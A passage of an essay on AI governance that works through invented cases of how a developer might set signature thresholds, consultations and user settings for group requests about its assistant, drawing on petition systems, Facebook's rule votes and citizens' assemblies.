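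Using a language model to write the missing text can damage the resource it is supposed to create. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* calls for monitoring "prestige drift", in which dialect text moves towards the more prestigious variety, and for preventing synthetic text from being recycled as data. Both require people who know the dialect well. A community with its own recordings and fluent speakers can considerably reduce the developer's costs and, like Te Hiku Media, can set conditions before agreeing to help.

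## Setting thresholds for an AI system: three worked cases

Suppose a developer with 500 million users wants a public procedure for handling requests from groups. Its rules, the three groups that approach it, and any numbers in its scheme without a named source are also invented.

### Matching the threshold to the entitlement

On the British Parliament's petitions website, a petition needs five supporters before staff check and publish it, according to UK Government and Parliament's *How petitions work*. At 10,000 signatures the government responds, and at 100,000 Parliament considers the petition for a debate and almost always holds one. No number of signatures obliges the government to do what petitioners ask.

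The invented developer uses a similar ladder, but only the first two steps have a fixed number:

| Entitlement | What the group must show | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 100 supporters with verified phone numbers | Publication, and a check on whether an existing setting already does the job |
| Consultation | 25,000 supporters with anonymous credentials | A meeting, a consultation with other people affected, and a reply with reasons within 90 days |
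| Accommodation for members | Enough likely users to justify the cost, or an individual claim of conscience | A setting that members can switch on |
| Change for everyone | Good answers to three questions, whatever the group's size | A change in every user's assistant |

Submission can be easy because a bad request wastes only a few minutes. A consultation takes weeks of staff time, so the developer asks for 25,000 supporters, or 0.005% of its 500 million users. This threshold is fairly generous, since 10,000 signatures are about 0.014% of the British population, and the same share of the developer's users would be about 72,000. Phone verification is too weak a check at this level, because 25,000 fake American verifications would cost only $6,500 at the price the Cambridge researchers reported.

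For a change for everyone, the developer asks three questions and agrees only if the answer to each is yes:

1. Does the claim concern the group's own safety or its own material, rather than how other people live?
2. Would the claim go unmet if only the members' assistants changed?
3. Is the loss to other users small compared with the harm to the group?

The first question draws on a distinction in the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) between personal preferences, about what people get themselves, and external preferences, about what other people get. Dworkin argued that counting external preferences fails to treat people as equals, because what someone receives then depends on what others think of her. The distinction is not always clear, since a patient who wants her medical records kept private also has a preference about what other people may read. The developer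 therefore asks whose material or safety is at stake, not just whether a request affects outsiders.

Two other British rules are worth copying. The website rejects a petition that asks for the same action as one already open, which encourages supporters to combine. The committee of MPs that runs the site can take up a petition before it reaches 100,000 signatures, which gives small groups another way to be heard. The committee ignores petitions hosted on other websites, but an AI developer should consider them, because people who have never used an assistant can still have good reason to object to what it tells others about them.

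### Three requests

Three groups now apply. Thirty thousand believers want no scheduled messages on their rest day. An organisation that claims four million supporters wants the assistant to stop giving anyone information on contraception. A people of 900 wants the assistant not to reproduce its sacred songs for anyone.

| Step | Rest day | Contraception | Sacred songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Hold members' scheduled messages | Withhold information from all users | Withhold the songs from all users |
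| Base population: whose assistants would change | Believers who choose the setting | 500 million users | 500 million users |
| Count | 30,000 | 4 million claimed | 900, of whom about 55 are users |
| Identity check | None for the setting | Credentials, then a random sample | Proof that the request comes from the people's council |
| Authority to speak | Each member decides for herself | A survey of members | The council, with time for others to object |
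| Effect on others | Almost none | Loss of health information | Loss of the songs' words and music |
| Decision | Build the setting | Consult, reply and refuse | Agree, within narrow limits |
| Appeal | By any believer | On the reasons given | By the council or a user whose request the assistant blocked |
| Renewal | None while people use it | New request after two years | None, but the council can lift the restriction |

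### The rest day

The believers want their assistants to hold back news digests, suggestions and routine reminders from sunset on Friday to sunset on Saturday. The assistant already lets users choose quiet hours, but only at fixed times. In London the sun sets before 4 p.m. in December and after 9 p.m. in June, so a believer would have to keep changing the times. She needs a setting that follows local sunset times.

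Such a setting affects only the people who switch it on, so the developer can skip the identity check but still needs to estimate how many people would use it. By the earlier calculation, 6,100 users would justify a setting based on a written instruction. If half the believers used it, there would be 15,000 users, and probably more, since other people who want a quiet evening could use it too.

The setting should apply to a person's profile rather than the whole account, because a couple might share an account when only one of them is observant.

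The group's size matters only if the developer refuses and the believers want a meeting and a written explanation. They would then have to show 25,000 real supporters. The developer could recheck a random sample of 300 of the 30,000 names and accept the list if no more than 39 proved false. If only 25,000 names were real, a sample would contain 39 or fewer false names about 5% of the time.

### Information on contraception

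Four million people would be 0.8% of the developer's users and 160 times the number needed for a consultation. Even if the organisation had exaggerated its support a hundredfold, it would still be entitled to a consultation, so a precise count would be a waste of money.

Finding out what the members want is more useful. Suppose the developer contacts 1,000 of them at random and 600 reply, of whom 210 want the assistant to withhold the information from everyone and 390 do not. Depending on the views of the 400 who did not reply, support in the sample is between 21% and 61%. That corresponds to between 840,000 and 2.44 million members, before allowing for sampling error. The organisation clearly has enough support for a hearing, but its leaders cannot say they speak for four million people.

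The request then fails all three questions. It concerns what other people may learn, members can avoid the information without a ban, and the 496 million other users would lose information that affects their health.

More supporters would not change these answers. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, makes the general point that strong public support for a discriminatory policy would not make it just. In Europe, One of Us, the initiative on human embryos, collected its million signatures. So did a later, opposing campaign, *My Voice, My Choice*, whose European Citizens' Initiative page records 1,124,513 verified statements of support for safe and accessible abortion. If a million signatures had guaranteed the requested action, the European Union would have had to act for both sides. The Commission proposed no new law for either group. In response to the second, it said in February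 2026 that member states could use an existing EU fund to improve access.

The organisation can reasonably reply that the assistant already refuses some requests from everyone, that a small number of employees decided which ones, and that their moral views shouldn't outweigh those of four million people. The developer can answer that a rule against helping someone build a weapon protects other people, whereas a woman who asks about contraception is making a decision about her own body. But some members believe that certain methods end a human life, so they think another person is involved. Counting supporters cannot settle that disagreement. The developer's best argument is that leaving the information available lets each user act on her own beliefs, though this won't persuade someone who thinks a life is at stake.

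Two narrower requests could succeed. Members could have a setting that stops their own assistants from raising the subject. The organisation could also ask the developer to correct the assistant when it misstates the organisation's teaching. The correction would change answers for everyone, but only by removing an error about the organisation's own doctrine.

For appeals, the developer could borrow from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-418/18 P Puppinck and Others v Commission* (2019), which concerned One of Us. The judges mostly checked whether the Commission had given sufficient reasons and made no obvious error. They did not decide whether they would have made the same choice. An independent appeal panel with this role could stop the developer from ignoring the organisation, but could not impose the ban.

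### The sacred songs

About 6% of the world's population uses the developer's assistant. If the people of 900 use it at the same rate, about 55 of them have accounts, too few even to submit a request. The scheme therefore has to let a people's own government or recognised custodians apply without a count.

Their claim is based on authority over their own culture. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that communities have a legitimate interest in deciding how AI systems represent their traditions and collective knowledge. An article published by the United Nations (2026) calls for developers to obtain Indigenous peoples' consent at every stage from design to revision, and raises the question of who has "the power to say no".

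Waatea News' *AI Music Scraping Sparks Fears for Indigenous Cultural Rights* reports that works by Māori artists, including Stan Walker and Maisey Rika, appear to have been in datasets used to train AI systems. Lynell Tuffery Huria, an expert on Indigenous intellectual property, says the concern goes beyond copyright to cultural authority. The case for withholding is even stronger for songs that a people never released to the public.

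The request passes all three questions. The songs are the people's own material. A setting that applied only to the 900 would not help, because the harm happens when strangers receive the songs. Other users would lose the words and music but could still ask about the people, their history and the role of the songs in their lives.

The developer has to recognise the songs to withhold them, but the people may not want to hand over copies. They could instead make fingerprints on their own computer and share only those. A fingerprint is a short code that identifies a recording without containing it. Fingerprinting works well for copies of a known recording but may miss a new performance or a translation of the words.

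Traditional Knowledge Labels can help earlier in the process. As *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) explains, they attach a community's permissions to data as metadata that travels with it. A developer could use the labels to leave restricted recordings out of the next model's training data, although this would not exclude copies uploaded without a label.

The council's request should not settle who owns the songs, because a neighbouring people may sing some of them too, and some of the council's own people may want to share them. The developer could withhold the songs for 60 days while it invites objections, without publishing a list of titles. If nobody raises a serious objection, the restriction stays until the council lifts it. A later request to stop historians from describing the songs would be a new request, and it would probably fail the third question.

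### Changing one number at a time

The results differ in how much they depend on the numbers:

| Number changed | Original | New | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believers willing to verify their identity | All 30,000 | 24,000 | No right to a consultation, but the setting is unaffected |
| Believers who would use the setting | 15,000 | 6,000 | Just too few for a setting of their own |
| Supporters of the contraception request | 4 million | 20,000 | No right to a consultation |
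| Supporters of the contraception request | 4 million | 260 million | Still refused |
| Size of the people with sacred songs | 900 | 90 or 90,000 | No change |
| Answers the song filter wrongly blocks | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | The developer must improve the filter first |

The rest-day group is the most sensitive to small changes because it is close to two thresholds. If only a fifth of the believers would use the setting, the group falls 100 users short. The developer could then add a sunset option to the ordinary quiet hours instead, which would serve the believers without a setting designed for their religion.

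In the fourth row, the developer refuses a ban that 52% of its users support. Everyone in that majority can already avoid the information, so a ban would only add control over the other 48%. This makes the refusal defensible even if it seems undemocratic. It would be harder to defend if the majority wanted something they could not get through their own settings.

For the songs, the filter's accuracy matters far more than the size of the group. Suppose the assistant gives one billion answers a year that contain lyrics or music. If the filter wrongly blocks one in a million of them, users lose 1,000 answers a year. If it wrongly blocks one in 10,000, they lose 100,000, or 111 for each member of the people. At that rate, other users could fairly say that their loss was no longer small.

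### Randomly selected panels

A developer could put every question to a panel of randomly chosen users instead of giving groups standing. Nobody can pack such a panel with fake accounts, and well-organised groups get no extra seats. Its members also have time to hear evidence. In the research that Enríquez, Pei and Pentland review, people who deliberate learn more about the issue, often reconsider their opinions, and are more willing to accept a decision they dislike if they consider the process fair. Such a panel would be a better way to judge the contraception request than a petition.

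But citizens' assemblies usually have only 50 to 200 members. A panel of 200 drawn from 500 million users has about an 80% chance of including one of the four million people in the organisation. It has a 1.2% chance of including one of the 30,000 believers, and about a one in 45,000 chance of including one of the people with the sacred songs. Panel members are unlikely to put a problem on the agenda if they have never heard of it.

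Quotas help only with characteristics that the organisers thought of. Sana and colleagues set quotas for one characteristic at a time, so a panel can have the right number of people from each religion and each age group and still have no young members of a particular religion. British Columbia dealt with a similar gap when it convened a Citizens' Assembly on its voting system in 2004. According to *An Assessment of the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform* (Redekop, 2005), the organisers added two members from the Aboriginal community to the 158 people chosen more or less at random. Choosing which community should get the extra places was itself a decision about group standing.

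Panels are therefore better at deciding on requests than at identifying them. The hypothetical developer could let groups submit requests and ask a panel the third question, whether the loss to other users is acceptable.

### Individual settings alone

If the developer relies on settings, it doesn't have to count or identify anybody, no leader can speak for reluctant members, and a person with unusual beliefs gets the same treatment as a member of a large church. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a growing tension between majority control of AI and aligning models with individual users or small groups. Settings avoid much of that tension and resolve the rest-day case completely.

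User settings cannot resolve the case of the songs, because 900 people who change their own assistants do not affect what strangers receive. Some other decisions have to be the same for everybody. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) gives the examples of a model's constitution and a shared safety policy, which cannot always preserve every disagreement indefinitely. Somebody also has to choose the defaults for users who never open the settings menu. A developer should try a setting first and use group standing for the cases that settings cannot resolve.

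### Elected legislatures

The best case for leaving these decisions to legislatures is that a company has no mandate to decide who may learn about contraception. Legislators have to weigh competing claims in public, voters can remove them, and courts can review their laws. This argument seems sound for basic rights. A legislature could forbid developers to withhold lawful health information, or give peoples an enforceable claim over their sacred material.

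The 500 million users live under many legislatures, though, which will disagree. Some users cannot vote in free elections. If one country bans information on contraception, the developer has to decide how to respond, but the ban gives it no reason to withhold the information elsewhere. A people of 900 also has very few votes, and may live in a state that once suppressed its songs. No parliament has time to consider when an assistant should send reminders. Laws can set limits and require large developers to have a fair procedure, but most individual requests will still reach the developer.

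### Who may set the numbers

When Facebook let users vote on the site's rules, the company itself chose the turnout that would make a vote binding. It required 30% of users to take part. In 2009 that meant 60 million people, but just over 600,000 voted, according to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*. Facebook said it would adopt the new rules anyway, and would consider lowering the threshold.

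The turnout required for a binding vote was still 30% of users in December 2012, when Facebook had more than a billion. Schrage (2012), in *Our Site Governance Vote*, reports that 668,872 people voted and 589,141 of them, or 88%, wanted to keep the existing policies. The vote was only advisory because a binding result required more than 300 million voters, so the company adopted its proposed changes, which also abolished future votes.

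Starting a vote, by contrast, had taken only 7,000 comments, and Facebook complained that this rewarded quantity over quality, according to DW's *Facebook in the firing line*. An Oxford Internet Institute commentary called another vote, in June 2012, a farce and accused Facebook of designing the outcome. Facebook's intentions are hard to prove, and Schrage says the company used emails and news feeds to encourage people to vote in December. But Facebook had known since 2009 that turnout could be a hundredth of what the rule required.

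Elected politicians have a similar conflict of interest. In 2014 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a rule that parties needed 3% of the vote to win German seats in the European Parliament. *Three-percent electoral threshold in the law governing European elections unconstitutional* (2014) explains that a parliamentary majority acts partly in its own interest when it writes election law, so judges must review such rules strictly. The judges in this case wanted reliable evidence that small parties would stop the European Parliament from functioning, but found only speculation.

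The court decided by five votes to three. Justice Müller objected that the legislature should be allowed to judge an uncertain risk for itself. The ruling did not bar thresholds permanently. Table.Media's *Federal Constitutional Court* (2024) reports that the court later rejected complaints against a threshold of between 2% and 5% for future European elections.

The requirement for evidence would work well for an AI developer. If the hypothetical company wanted to raise its consultation threshold from 25,000 to 100,000, it should have to show that consultations had already overwhelmed its staff.

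Groups that already have a developer's attention should not set the threshold either, because they gain from a number just below their own size. They could also influence what a request has to look like. In *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria 2026), the anthropologist Webb Keane warns that treating religion as a rule book risks favouring some traditions and distorting others. The rest-day request is easy to process because it is a rule with clear hours. A community whose religion consists mainly of rituals and relationships might struggle to express its request as a rule like this. Invitations do not solve the problem, since a group that the developer overlooks has no number to aim for. Anthropic plans to extend its dialogues to legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions, but it still chooses whom to invite.

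The political theorist Dennis Thompson put the general problem in the title of his 2008 chapter on the British Columbia assembly, *Who Should Govern Who Governs?* The province used ordinary citizens because legislators may choose election rules that help them stay in office (Participedia). The assembly proposed a new voting system, which then went to a referendum. It needed 60% of the vote (Ratner, *The BC Citizens' Assembly*) and failed with nearly 58%. Requiring more than a bare majority for such a basic change is defensible, but the requirement was set by legislators who had won their seats under the old system.

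Published proposals for AI address who should decide, without supplying a number. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, describe six levels of democratic control over a company's decisions:

- Level 0: the company decides alone.
- Level 1: a democratic process, such as a citizens' assembly, gives advice.
- Level 2: the process produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under rules fixed in advance.
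- Level 3: the decision is binding if it is feasible.
- Level 4: a binding process starts automatically when a stated condition is met.
- Level 5: democratic bodies also control when and how such processes start.

Facebook's system looked like level 4 because 7,000 comments started a vote automatically, but in practice it was closer to level 1 because the quorum left the company free to ignore the result. A consultation threshold like the invented developer's would also start a process automatically, but that process would produce only advice and a reply. Deciding who may change that threshold belongs to level 5. Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving up the levels before a process is good enough, since the company could bind itself to a badly made decision.

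Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, consider how much weight each group's preferences should get at different stages of building an AI system. They argue that this should itself be a democratic decision, because developers could otherwise use technical arguments to override what the public wants. They suggest a deliberative council advised by experts, but do not design it.

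For the invented developer, a panel of 150 users drawn by lot could set the numbers every three years. It would hear from the company, groups that had qualified and groups that had narrowly failed, but none of them could vote. New numbers would apply only to later requests, so nobody could raise a threshold to stop a group that was about to reach it. The panel should not be able to abolish the separate route for peoples and individual believers, because a panel this size would rarely include anyone from a very small group.

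Someone also has to write the rules for choosing the panel, and at first that would be the developer. The developer would still have some influence, for example over which experts the panel heard. But it would have less control over the result than if it chose the threshold itself, provided that outsiders could check how the panel was drawn.
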